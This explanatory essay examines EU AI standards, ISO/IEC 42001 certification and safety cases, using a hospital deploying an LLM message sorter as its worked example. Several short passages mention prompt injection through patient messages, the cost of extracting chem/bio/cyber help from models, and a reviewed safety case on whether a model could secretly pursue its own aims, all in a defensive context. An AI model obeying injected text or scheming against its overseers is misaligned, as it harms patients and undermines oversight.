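Suppose a recruitment tool wrongly rejects 8% of qualified men and 12% of qualified women. Someone has to decide whether that gap is acceptable, which is a question of equal treatment as much as engineering. If a harmonised standard sets the limit, an expert committee has made that decision, and companies across the EU can rely on it.

Critics doubt that standards bodies should have this power. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023) found that they seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. In a January letter, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that building such rights into a product safety law might appear to be a new challenge, and that the drafting of harmonised standards would have to address it properly. It also wrote that it was not responsible for the standards' content or how the bodies produced them.

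Corporate Europe Observatory, which received that letter, campaigns against corporate lobbying. It counted 143 members of JTC 21 and found that 55% represented companies or consultancies and 9% civil society, Euronews (2025) reported. The Commission cites a questionnaire from the committee's own inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The two counts use different categories, so a self-employed consultant might be an "independent" in one and a consultancy in the other. Outsiders can't easily resolve the difference because the official list of members omits their professional affiliations.

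Secrecy strengthens the objection. The standards bodies share working documents only with participants, and their code of conduct restricts members from revealing who else took part or whom they work for. The Commission says it would have to refuse requests for preparatory documents because releasing them would harm the bodies' commercial interests.

The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and in 2024 it ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. But the Commission argues that a standard becomes part of the law only once the Official Journal has cited it, and that the ruling therefore does not cover drafts or minutes. On that reading, the public gains a right to read a standard only after the committee has made its choices. The Court has not decided the point, as the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted in *Meeting concerning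 how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026).

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to Anjinho in July 2025. In its reply to her, the Commission accepted a larger role than it had in the January letter, including detailed monitoring of the drafting. In her decision of 25 November 2026, summarised in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Anjinho found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. But she asked it to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and her office put this request in the headline of its announcement, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

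Defenders of the system reply that somebody has to turn vague legal duties into something an inspector can check. The law firm CMS, in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, says the draft of EN 18286 translates Article 17 into concrete controls that organisations can implement and audit. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting, took part in the work from the beginning. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), it welcomes the result as a way to turn legal requirements into processes that others can verify. The Commission adds that the work needs industry's technical knowledge and that companies will be the main users of the standards.

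ANEC's support is somewhat credible because it has no product to sell. But it receives about €1.37 million a year from the EU for its work on standards in all fields, which helps it attend the meetings but may make it less inclined to reject the system. The Commission reports that groups like ANEC still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

However, verifying a process does not determine whether the gap between 8% and 12% is too large. If the standard sets no limit, the recruitment company chooses one itself, in a meeting even more private than the committee's.

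## The arguments for and against relying on standards

A large part of the case for relying on published standards is that they make it harder for a company to set its own limits in private and then choose the tests that show it has met them. The case against starts with the fact that their drafters don't know where people will use a system or what will happen when it makes a mistake.

### What standards add

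Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that without standards, every provider would have to invent its own way to prove that its system was good enough, and assessors would have to interpret evidence that differed from one provider to the next. They want standards to specify testing methods, the layout of documentation and the contents of logs. They also suggest that providers publish a statement of which functions they have and have not tested.

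A clinic can't rank message sorters from three companies if one reports accuracy on messages that physicians made up for the test, another reports the share of real emergencies its product caught, and the third reports how many nurses would recommend its product. Accuracy could also badly mislead the clinic, as it would have for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the Medicaid messages. If a standard made all three companies report missed emergencies on the same kind of messages, the clinic could at least discard the worst product before trying the others on its own patients.

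A common format also makes omissions easier to spot. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used a set of reporting criteria called STREAM to compare documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind about tests of whether new models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. The researchers could look for the same details in each company's documents and note what was missing.

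Standards can also hold careless companies to a minimum. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes how Anthropic gave early access to a model that could help attackers break into computer systems to selected companies and government agencies, which used the time to find and repair weaknesses before the wider release. SecureBio calls this "an ad hoc success" because it depended on one company choosing to act responsibly. A competitor could have skipped the early access period, and a binding standard would have discouraged it from doing so.

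The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) policy paper *AI governance and standards* (2025) makes cost a central argument for shared international standards. It says they prevent duplicated work and help small firms satisfy customers and regulators. If forty hospitals each reviewed ten vendors from scratch, they would carry out 400 reviews. Ten certification audits could replace the part of those reviews in which hospitals ask every vendor the same questions. The ICC represents the businesses that would save money and gives no figures, but the saving is plausible wherever the questions are the same.

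Another argument for standards comes from *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026), which criticizes the safety frameworks that developers of the most powerful models write for themselves. The developer chooses which risks to cover, sets the thresholds and decides whether its own safeguards are sufficient. An outside standard can take some of those decisions away from the developer, and an outside auditor can check others.

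NABCB, India's accreditation board, reproduces the rules for auditors in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). A body that certifies an organisation's AI management may not advise that organisation on AI or carry out its internal audits. The client normally pays for the certification audit, so auditors still face some pressure to be lenient.

### Certification in place of a customer's own review

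Some companies present certification as a reason not to examine a vendor at all. Aventra, a Malaysian company that sells staff-management software, obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in October 2026. Corporate customers often spend months on their own risk reviews before buying such software. According to Aventra Group's *Among the Giants* (2026), the certified framework lets customers "entirely bypass these multi-month vendor review cycles on day one".

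The certification company DEKRA (2025) makes the milder claim that its certificate gives "independent proof" that an AI programme meets recognised requirements for safety and security. "Programme" here means the way an organisation manages AI, though a buyer reading quickly could take it to mean the software.

The certifiers' rules contradict the stronger reading. Under the rules NABCB sets out, a certificate for AI management must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The certifier must also have an enforceable agreement that bars the client from implying that its product is certified. Aventra doesn't call its software certified, but a customer who skipped the review because of the certificate would be treating the software as if it were.

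An employer could reasonably skip some of the review, because the auditors have already looked at whether Aventra assesses risks and corrects failures. The certificate has to identify the version of the statement of applicability behind it, so the employer also knows which document to ask for. But the auditors haven't checked whether the software would plan fair shifts for this employer's part-time staff, or whether its managers would notice if the shifts were unfair.

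A certificate also has more modest uses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as evidence of due care, which a company could present if sued for negligence. The ICC suggests that governments could treat conformity with a standard as sufficient for meeting a regulation, though it acknowledges that standards are no substitute for government and often lag behind the technology. Both uses concern a company's legal position, whereas Aventra's customers would be relying on the certificate as assurance that the product was safe to use.

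A comment on *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compares AI to a metal rod in a car. Abolishing a safety standard would not weaken a rod that meets it, but it would be foolish to build a car with a rod for which no standard existed, presumably because nobody would have good grounds to trust it. On this view, a standard gives the buyer evidence that is only as good as the match between the tests and the buyer's use. An engineer can state in advance what load a rod will carry, but the developer of a language model often can't say whether it will be used to advise on paint or to sort emergencies.

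### The argument against sufficiency

The case against relying on compliance alone has three premises:

1. Harm depends on the whole system in use, including the people around the AI.
2. The amount of error that people can tolerate differs from one setting to another.
3. A horizontal standard, which applies to AI in every sector, cannot set the right threshold for every setting.

If all three are true, an organisation can fully meet a horizontal standard and still run an unsafe deployment. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, arguing that ISO certification concerns whether an organisation followed the right procedures, not whether a particular system should run in a particular hospital.

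**Harm depends on the whole system.** *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) uses the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. An email about an urgent deadline could come from a colleague or a criminal. The page behind the link makes the email harmful, and the model never sees that page. To be sure that a model never wrote phishing emails, its developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, for instance in software that scans incoming mail.

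They limit this argument mainly to misuse. They think it applies less strongly to accidents and bias, and they exclude people's reliance on flawed medical advice, where they think studying the model makes sense. A tool that misses emergencies is closer to those cases than to phishing, so the first premise needs other support for such a tool.

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) explains how software can meet a fairness guarantee while the court using it still treats groups differently. Many American courts give judges a computer-generated score that predicts whether a defendant will miss a hearing, and the judge then decides whether to release the defendant before trial. Suppose a vendor guarantees that its tool recommends release at equal rates, and it does so for 70% of black defendants and 70% of white ones. If judges overrule one in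 seven of the recommendations to release black defendants and otherwise follow the tool, they release 60% of black defendants and 70% of white ones. These percentages are invented, but the paper cites research showing that judges do not follow such recommendations consistently.

Singhal adds that when many organisations use the same model, a systematic flaw reaches all of them at once unless something downstream catches it. A nurse who reads the unflagged messages might be a clinic's only protection against a fault that its supplier, the supplier's auditor and every other customer have missed. Singhal accepts that safeguards inside the model are necessary, and treats their effectiveness as an open empirical question. The essay shows how a company could fully satisfy a framework and still be unsafe, but not how often that happens.

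**The tolerable error depends on the use.** Bisconti and Galisai point out that a miss rate people would accept in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. The kind of error matters too. If software wrongly rejects a job application, the applicant loses the chance at the job, whereas if it wrongly passes a weak one, the employer holds an unnecessary interview. In a criminal court, wrongly rating someone as dangerous can keep that person in jail.

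Settings can differ even within one field. Selbst and colleagues warn that concerns about fairness vary enough between jurisdictions that a tool built for one court may not suit another. They cite an older example from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied light bulbs and generators that French engineers had developed for West Africa. The equipment failed there, and the engineers had not considered how villagers might share a generator or pay for electricity, which no test of the generator alone would have revealed.

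**A horizontal standard cannot set every threshold.** Bisconti and Galisai write that it can require risk management, good documentation and certain kinds of test, but that any single performance threshold would be meaningless in some of the sectors it covered. Adopting the strictest threshold that any sector needs would burden the paint adviser for little benefit. A worse problem is that reducing one error usually increases another. The simple classifier that Basu and colleagues tested caught nearly every hazard only by flagging most of the harmless messages too. It would have met a requirement to catch 95% of hazards, but it would be practical for few clinics.

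If a standard required residual risk to be tolerable in every deployment, any compliant system would be safe by definition. But an auditor would then have to judge each deployment on its own evidence, which is the work a certificate was supposed to save.

These premises still allow compliance to count as some evidence, and they don't show that a safeguard designed for one setting will work in that setting. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) proposes a method that leaves the auditor's finding on ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged and adds a separate assessment of the deployed system, in this case AI that controls physical equipment.

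### The same tool in two clinics

A little arithmetic shows how much the setting can matter even when the tool's error rates stay the same. Take a tool that catches 90% of urgent messages and wrongly flags 10% of the others. One clinic uses it where 10% of messages are urgent, and another where 1% are. For every 1,000 messages:

| | 10% urgent | 1% urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages | 100 | 10 |
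| Urgent messages caught | 90 | 9 |
| Other messages wrongly flagged | 90 | 99 |
| All flags | 180 | 108 |
| Share of flags that are right | 50% | 8%, or one in twelve |
| Urgent messages missed | 10 | 1 |

If a share *p* of all messages are urgent, and the tool flags a share *c* of those and a share *w* of the rest, the share of its flags that are right is *cp* / (*cp* + *w*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is small, so many messages are not urgent that false alarms far outnumber the real emergencies flagged.

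If a nurse takes three minutes to read each flagged message, the first clinic finds one emergency for every six minutes of reading and the second finds one for every 36. Nurses at the second clinic see eleven false alarms for each real emergency, so they may start to skim. The second clinic would need a tool that wrongly flagged about 0.9% of non-emergency messages, instead of 10%, for half of its flags to be right.

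The tool misses one emergency per 1,000 messages in the second clinic and ten in the first. If a standard capped missed emergencies per 1,000 messages, the tool might therefore pass in the second clinic and fail in the first. If the standard instead required half of all flags to be right, the results would be reversed.

The same effect can make a tool look better in testing than in real use. With these error rates, 95% of a tool's flags would be correct on Basu and colleagues' scripted scenarios, where 66% of messages were hazards, but only 44% would be correct on their real messages, where 8% were hazards. The true gap could be wider, because error rates can also rise when patients use slang that the scripts lack.

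### Thresholds from sector profiles

Bisconti and Galisai accept that horizontal standards can't set these thresholds, but still consider standards essential. They propose a horizontal standard that would define families of tests, such as tests of how well a system handles unfamiliar data and whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A profile for each sector would then specify the operating conditions and pass marks.

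A clinical profile for triage could require a minimum sensitivity (the share of urgent messages the tool catches) and a minimum specificity (the share of non-urgent messages it does not flag as urgent). These minimums would apply at defined ranges of prevalence, the share of all messages that are urgent. The profile could also require the tool's confidence estimates to be reliable across specified demographic groups. A profile for rail transport could use the same families of tests with entirely different limits.

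This answers much of the third premise. If the profile covered clinics where 5% to 15% of messages are urgent, the clinic with 1% would know that the profile's evidence did not apply to it. But the drafters would have to choose the range carefully. The tool could qualify for both clinics under a profile covering 1% to 10%, although half of its flags are right in one clinic and only one in twelve is right in the other.

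The committee writing a profile also can't know how many nurses are on duty or who reads the unflagged messages, so a profile reduces what has to be decided locally but doesn't eliminate it. The committee would face the same objections about expertise and legitimacy as the drafters of other standards. Bisconti and Galisai also mention the risk that the medical and AI authorities each assume the other is checking a particular safeguard.

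Bisconti and Galisai's own scheme includes a good deal of tailoring. The provider would build an assurance case, or safety case, and update it whenever the model, the data or the conditions of use changed. Critics dispute how well such cases work for AI. Where nobody yet knows the right threshold, Bisconti and Galisai suggest releasing the system to a few users first and widening access while watching for early signs of harm.

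### Hazards that barely change between uses

The second premise is weaker for some dangers. Instructions for making a nerve agent are about as dangerous coming from a chatbot that gives paint advice as from any other chatbot. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the deployment.

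Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a model should refuse to produce some content, such as sexual images of children, whatever the user's purpose. They were more doubtful about biological weapons, arguing in 2024 that the information was already on the internet, that the laboratory work was harder than finding it, and that most of a weapon-maker's questions would look like ordinary biology. Models have become far more capable since then, so these arguments don't settle how much help a model could give now. A refusal can also slow someone down even if it doesn't block every innocent-looking question.

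Developers' protections against this kind of misuse are very uneven. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the estimated cost of reliably getting help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks varied more than a hundredfold across the four leading models tested. An attacker can pick the least protected model, so raising the minimum level of protection may achieve more than strengthening the best-protected model. Deployers can hardly be expected to build these protections themselves, since a home-improvement chain, for example, has no reason to employ experts on nerve agents.

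How a model is deployed still matters, because a vaccine laboratory may need answers that an AI paint adviser should refuse. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report published by the research organisation GovAI, recommends shared benchmarks that include how often a safeguard blocks harmless questions. But it also recommends that developers report results for each major way of offering a model, because different customers may get the same model with different safeguards. Vetted researchers would get special access, with extra oversight to compensate.

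### The weaknesses of home-made safeguards

Supporters of standards can reply that a safeguard a clinic designs for itself may never have been independently tested, and that the people who judge it may be the ones who chose it and paid for it. Singhal's complaint about developers who set and mark their own tests applies equally to a hospital that judges its own safeguards. Local knowledge doesn't guarantee a better result either. GPT-5.5 caught fewer hazards after Basu and colleagues showed it messages that physicians had already labelled.

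Small organisations also struggle to collect enough rare cases to test a tool reliably. If 1% of a clinic's messages are urgent, a test on 500 messages can be expected to include about five urgent ones. A tool that normally misses 30% of emergencies has a 17% chance of catching all five, and a tool that misses 10% has a 59% chance, so a perfect score would be weak evidence that the tool is reliable. To be 95% confident that a tool catches more than 80% of emergencies, the clinic would need about fourteen urgent messages with no misses, which means reading roughly 1,400 messages by hand. If the tool missed even one, the clinic would have to read more.

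Shared tests can pool messages from many clinics and include hundreds of emergencies. Bisconti and Galisai acknowledge that these tests also have weaknesses, since a model can give different answers to the same input and a small change in the data can cause a large drop in performance. They want laboratories to repeat each test under controlled changes and report how much the results vary. A buyer would then see, for example, that a sorter caught between 84% and 91% of emergencies, rather than a single figure of 90%.

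The small clinic could then estimate the catch rate from the shared test, as long as the test messages resembled its own patients' messages. It could use its own 500 messages to estimate roughly how many are urgent and how many false alarms its nurses would have to read. The shared test can't supply those two numbers, and the clinic can measure them without finding hundreds of emergencies.

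## How safeguards are tailored to one deployment

Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 patient messages a week and buys a tool to sort them, which runs on another company's language model. Researchers have tested several of the choices such a hospital would face.

### Purpose, hazards and error limits

Staff begin by writing down what the sorter is for. They can describe its output as actions rather than diagnoses. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) uses four levels: care at home, a routine appointment, review by a clinician within 24 to 48 hours, and emergency care. Staff also need to write down the sorter's limits. The hospital might send photographs, and messages in untested languages, straight to a nurse. It also decides that the sorter will never reply to patients.

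Next, staff and the people who now handle messages list the hazards together. A software developer would think of a missed heart attack without help, but nurses know about less obvious problems. In *The Effects of an Online Patient Portal*, nurses at a cancer clinic described having to deal with every incoming message, including questions they weren't qualified to answer. A sorter could flag an emergency correctly and still send it to someone who can't act on it. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026), which presents models that order an inbox by urgency, warns that a minor request could stay at the bottom while more urgent ones keep arriving, and that models may misjudge some groups of patients.

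The hospital then sets its error limits before it sees any results. Basu and colleagues based their 80% thresholds on a trial of IDx-DR, an AI system that diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a doctor. A hospital could instead start from how much worse it is to miss a hazard than to raise a false alarm. In one tool that Basu and colleagues tested, the penalty for missing a hazard was 25 times that for a false alarm. If *p* is the chance that a message describes a hazard, the message is worth reading when 25*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1 in 26 (3.8%). Clinicians may want a different ratio, but to choose one they must decide how many harmless messages they would read to find one emergency.

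### Testing on the hospital's own messages

The test needs real messages, with labels from clinicians who can't see the sorter's answers. For their main comparison, Basu and colleagues built and adjusted the tools on 1,280 messages, then fixed the cut-offs before running the tools on the 2,000 test messages. This kept them from picking cut-offs that happened to suit the test messages.

Scripted messages are a poor substitute for real ones. The labelled examples helped GPT-5.5 catch all 27 hazards in the scripted set, up from 23, but made it miss more hazards in real messages. Labels from another model are also risky. Zhou and Li had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label 300 messages, then checked the labels themselves and changed 114.

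If the hospital's messages resembled the Medicaid ones, the results would be disappointing. In one arrangement, clinicians would read 729 of every 1,000 messages and find 85% of the hazards, compared with 73% if they chose the 729 at random. In the arrangement that combined thirteen tools, they would read 878 and find 94%, compared with 88% at random. At three minutes a message, this would save about six of the fifty hours a week that the hospital's nurses spend reading. Of the 244 test messages that it would have left unread, 10 (4.1%) described hazards. Under the 25-to-1 weighting, that rate is high enough that the nurses should read those messages too, although ten cases are too few to be sure.

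The hospital therefore limits the sorter to setting the order in which nurses read messages, and they will read every message on the day it arrives. GPT-5.5 flagged 15% of the Medicaid messages, including 32% of the hazards, so about a third of emergencies would go to the front of the queue.

Emergencies that the sorter misses would wait longer. Suppose 200 messages are waiting when two nurses start work. They spend the first 45 minutes on flagged messages, so a missed emergency could wait up to 45 minutes longer than if they had read in order of arrival. Across all emergencies, a nurse would reach the message about 25 minutes sooner on average. The clinicians have to decide whether that gain justifies the extra delay for some patients.

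### Permissions, filters and handover

The sorter needs permission only to read incoming messages and set their priority. The hospital should withhold all other permissions, including the ability to send replies, close messages or change appointments. It should set these limits in the sorter's user account as well as in its instructions, because a message can contain text that makes a model disregard its instructions (prompt injection). A patient who tried this could still get their message a higher priority, but couldn't make the sorter cancel someone's appointment.

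Many deployers also add a filter that screens a model's inputs and outputs. *AI Ethics by Design* (Šekrst, McHugh and Cefalu, 2024) argues that each organisation should write its own filter policy, a set of rules with an action to take under each. All three authors are affiliated with Preamble, which sells such products. Still, a hospital has good reason to follow their advice, because a general filter might block a message about an overdose or self-harm as dangerous content. The hospital's own policy would move that message to the front of the queue and alert a nurse.

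The hospital also decides when a person takes over. A nurse handles any message outside the stated use, and the whole inbox returns to order of arrival if the sorter stops working. The sorter can also fail on individual messages. In Zhou and Li's tests, up to 2.7% of a model's answers contained no usable label, which would mean as many as 27 messages a week at this hospital. Checking the first model with a second helps only partly, because Zhou and Li found that agreement between two models was reliable when both chose care at home but not when both chose urgent review.

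### Staged release and monitoring

The sorter first runs in shadow mode, processing live messages without showing staff its output. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends this stage because live data reflect the real mix of cases, which older data may not. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes running X-ray software in shadow mode in the UK and using the results to configure it and prepare a safety case for DCB0160, an NHS standard for organisations that put health software into use.

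The nurses still read everything in this stage, so the hospital can compare their decisions with the sorter's with little extra work. But nurses also miss emergencies, so staff should check which patients came to the emergency department in the following days. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials. Most reported accuracy and similar statistics, but far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians found in the same setting.

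If the shadow results are good enough, one clinic starts using the sorter's order, and the others follow later. Each step needs a named person who can switch the sorter off and a condition that staff have set in advance, such as four weeks in which no emergency waited more than two hours.

Monitoring can quickly detect a large decline in the share of hazards the sorter flags, but not a small one. The hospital would receive about 82 hazards a week. At that volume, staff would probably notice a fall from 32% to 20% within two weeks, but a fall to 28% could take two months to stand out from ordinary variation.

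Bisconti and Galisai want organisations to decide in advance which changes require a new evaluation. This hospital might test again whenever:

- the vendor changes the model, or the hospital changes its instructions or filter
- a new clinic, age group or language is added
- the sorter gains a new permission
- the share of hazards it flags falls below the limit, or a patient comes to serious harm

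*Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that little direct evidence exists on how organisations monitor, adapt and retire clinical AI in practice. So this part of the process rests more on engineering judgement than on measured results.

### Writing the safety case

A safety case brings this work together. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, uses the example of a pump that gives patients insulin. The main claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use". Hawkins first defines those words, then makes a separate claim about each hazard: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Each claim needs evidence. The hospital could write one part of its own case like this:

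| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The sorter does not cause unacceptable delays to emergencies |
| Context | Adults' messages in English, about 200 a day, with two nurses reading |
| Argument | Nurses read every message the same day, so a missed emergency is delayed rather than lost |
| Evidence | Staffing records, shadow-mode results and waiting times at the first clinic |
| Challenge | If one nurse is ill, some messages may stay unread overnight |
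| Response | A manager finds a second reader by noon |
| Residual risk | A missed emergency may wait up to 45 minutes longer; the medical director accepts this |

If the vendor replaces the model, the argument still holds, but the hospital has to repeat the shadow-mode test because the earlier results apply only to the old model. Adding a children's clinic would also change the context and the hazards, because parents would be describing someone else's symptoms. If managers later told nurses to read only flagged messages, the argument itself would fail, however well the sorter had done in tests.

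*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises AI developers whose safety cases focus mainly on the moment of release and rely on tests that found no dangerous behaviour. It points out that aviation engineers justify an aircraft's safety by the decisions they made throughout its design, and that testing is only one part of the argument. The hospital's most important safety decision was likewise about its nurses' work rather than the model.

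### Cars and medical devices

Car safety standards prescribe a general method and have engineers apply it to each vehicle. Under ISO 26262, which covers hazards from faults in a vehicle's electronics, engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the driving situation occurs and whether the driver could keep control. The rating determines how strict the development process must be, so the same part can face different requirements in two cars. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) notes that the standard also requires a safety case.

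ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, such as when a working camera misses a pedestrian in low sun. A sorter that misreads slang is a similar problem. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, including its training data. It is provisional, and ISO must eventually make it a full standard or withdraw it.

UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous vehicles, whose third edition appeared in 2023. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment, and lists many hazards and topics to consider. But it sets no pass mark for driving, so the company still has to argue that its vehicle is safe enough for the roads it will use.

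In *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), a panel of vehicle and robotics specialists advised companies to start from the intended use and define operating limits early. They gave the example of a model trained on high-resolution simulated images, which will fail if the real vehicle has a low-resolution camera. A standard can require engineers to check for such mismatches, but only the engineers know which camera they installed.

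Since 2022, American law has allowed medical device manufacturers to agree a plan for future changes with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. The plan lists the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. For instance, it might retrain its software on images from a new scanner, provided the software still detects a stated share of tumours.

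Such a plan resembles the hospital's list of reasons to re-test, except that an outside agency has reviewed the limits for that particular device.

### When a safety case becomes paperwork

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case written specifically for its type. The official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the extract in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

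Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, said in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that the ministry had outsourced the work to the aircraft's manufacturers. None of the crews or engineers at the Nimrod's base took part. Forty per cent of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been properly dealt with when officials signed off the document. The people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

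The engineer Nancy Leveson of MIT argues that the method itself encourages such mistakes. People trying to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence, and reviewers have the same bias. In *NYTimes*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson (2014) also doubts that regulators can find enough experts to judge a different argument from every company. Norway had about 100 specialists for 105 offshore oil installations, whereas the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. Civil aviation, which has one of the best safety records, relies on prescriptive rules rather than safety cases. Leveson adds that some American companies favoured safety cases because they hoped to avoid such rules.

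Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support safety cases, concede in *Safety Cases* that the evidence for the method's value is poor, though they say most safety methods have the same problem. They reject the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but take the risk of bias seriously. Prescriptive rules also depend on experience of past accidents, and hospitals using message sorters have much less of it than civil aviation.

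One remedy is to make the search for contrary evidence part of the job. Each time engineers add a claim, Hawkins wants them to look for challenges, which can show that the claim is false or that the evidence doesn't support it. According to BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, the software company's engineers record every doubt and argue that the system is unsafe, then try to eliminate the doubts. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) describes a full "countercase", an argument for the opposite of the main claim. At the hospital, a nurse could write one arguing that the sorter would delay the response to an emergency.

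Another approach is to have outsiders try to show that an AI system is unsafe to deploy. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes such a review of Google DeepMind's safety case on whether a model was capable of secretly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers found that the safety case's purpose was unclear, its hazard assessment was limited and some of its evidence gave only weak support. Their work shows that this kind of review can expose gaps, but not that it prevents accidents.

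Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable", provided that they are short and that the people who operate the equipment help write them. He wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. The Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, but Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry later rejected risk cases.

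### People, costs and small deployers

The hospital needs a clinician to take charge of the hazard list, someone who can run the tests, an administrator who controls permissions, and a reviewer who did not help choose the product. In England, DCB0160 already requires a clinician trained in risk management (the clinical safety officer) to oversee such work.

Labelling messages takes much of the time. If three physicians each labelled the same 2,000 messages at two minutes per message, they would need 200 hours in total. A smaller hospital could have one clinician label 1,000 messages in about 33 hours and a second check a sample. If hazards were as common as among the Medicaid patients, the 1,000 messages would include about 80.

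A small clinic that buys a model can't inspect or redesign it, but can require the vendor to name the model version and give notice before changing it. The clinic can also limit the sorter's permissions, run the sorter in shadow mode for a month, and keep people reading every message. It could also share labelled messages with similar clinics, if privacy rules allow.

A clinic could avoid sending patients' messages to an outside company by running small models on its own computers. In *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026), researchers trained such models on artificial messages. These models did much better than one that had only been given instructions. The test messages were also artificial, so a clinic would still have to test the models on real ones.

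The smallest clinics may not need a sorter. If 20 messages arrive in a day, one nurse can read them all in an hour.

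## What certification has achieved in other fields

No published study appears to compare the harm AI causes at organisations with and without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. There has been little time for one, since the standard dates from December 2023 and the rules for its auditors from 2025. Britain's accreditation service approved its first certifier for the standard, BSI, only in January 2026, according to CEPA, a think tank.

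The closest thing to outcome evidence comes from two studies cited in *CORTEX* (2025), a proposed method for scoring AI risks. Between them, the studies, one of logistics and one of clinical work, reported gains in resilience, reputation and customers' trust after organisations adopted the standard. A clinic could see all three gains even if its message sorter still missed as many emergencies as before.

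Research on older management standards often concerns business results too. *The economic value of accredited management systems certification report* (2026), from the British accreditation service UKAS, examines whether certified firms have higher revenue and productivity. But in a few fields researchers have measured injuries, insurance claims or pollution, and their results are the best available guide to what AI certificates might achieve.

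### Injuries at work

Like ISO/IEC 42001, OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work, requires certain procedures rather than a particular result. ISO (2025) counted 542,527 certificates for its successor, ISO 45001, in 2024, in a survey of sixteen standards that does not yet include ISO/IEC 42001.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces. Roughly 300 of the workplaces had certificates, according to BSI. They found that workplaces seeking certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, so a simple comparison of certified and uncertified workplaces would have wrongly attributed this existing difference to certification.

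They therefore matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, injuries per 100 workers might fall from 10 to 6 at certified sites and from 12 to 9 at uncertified ones. The certified sites would then have a third fewer injuries than the uncertified ones and 40% fewer than they started with, but both figures would exaggerate the effect of certification. Injuries fell by a quarter at the uncertified sites, so they would probably have fallen to 7.5 at the certified sites without certification. The estimated effect of certification is the further drop from 7.5 to 6, or 20%.

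Using the real data, the researchers also estimated a 20% reduction in injuries and illnesses, and a 24% reduction in cases serious enough to move a worker to another job or restrict their duties.

The method can't rule out every other explanation. If a company hired a better safety manager and applied for certification in the same year, the manager's work would look like an effect of the certificate. BSI, which sells certification, says the research "conclusively" proves the benefit of such a standard. Viswanathan and colleagues more cautiously call the research "promising evidence" that ISO 45001 will also distinguish safer workplaces.

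A customer choosing a supplier can benefit from both the earlier difference and the 20%, because the customer cares only that the certified workplace is safer. A factory manager deciding whether to apply for certification can count on the 20% at most.

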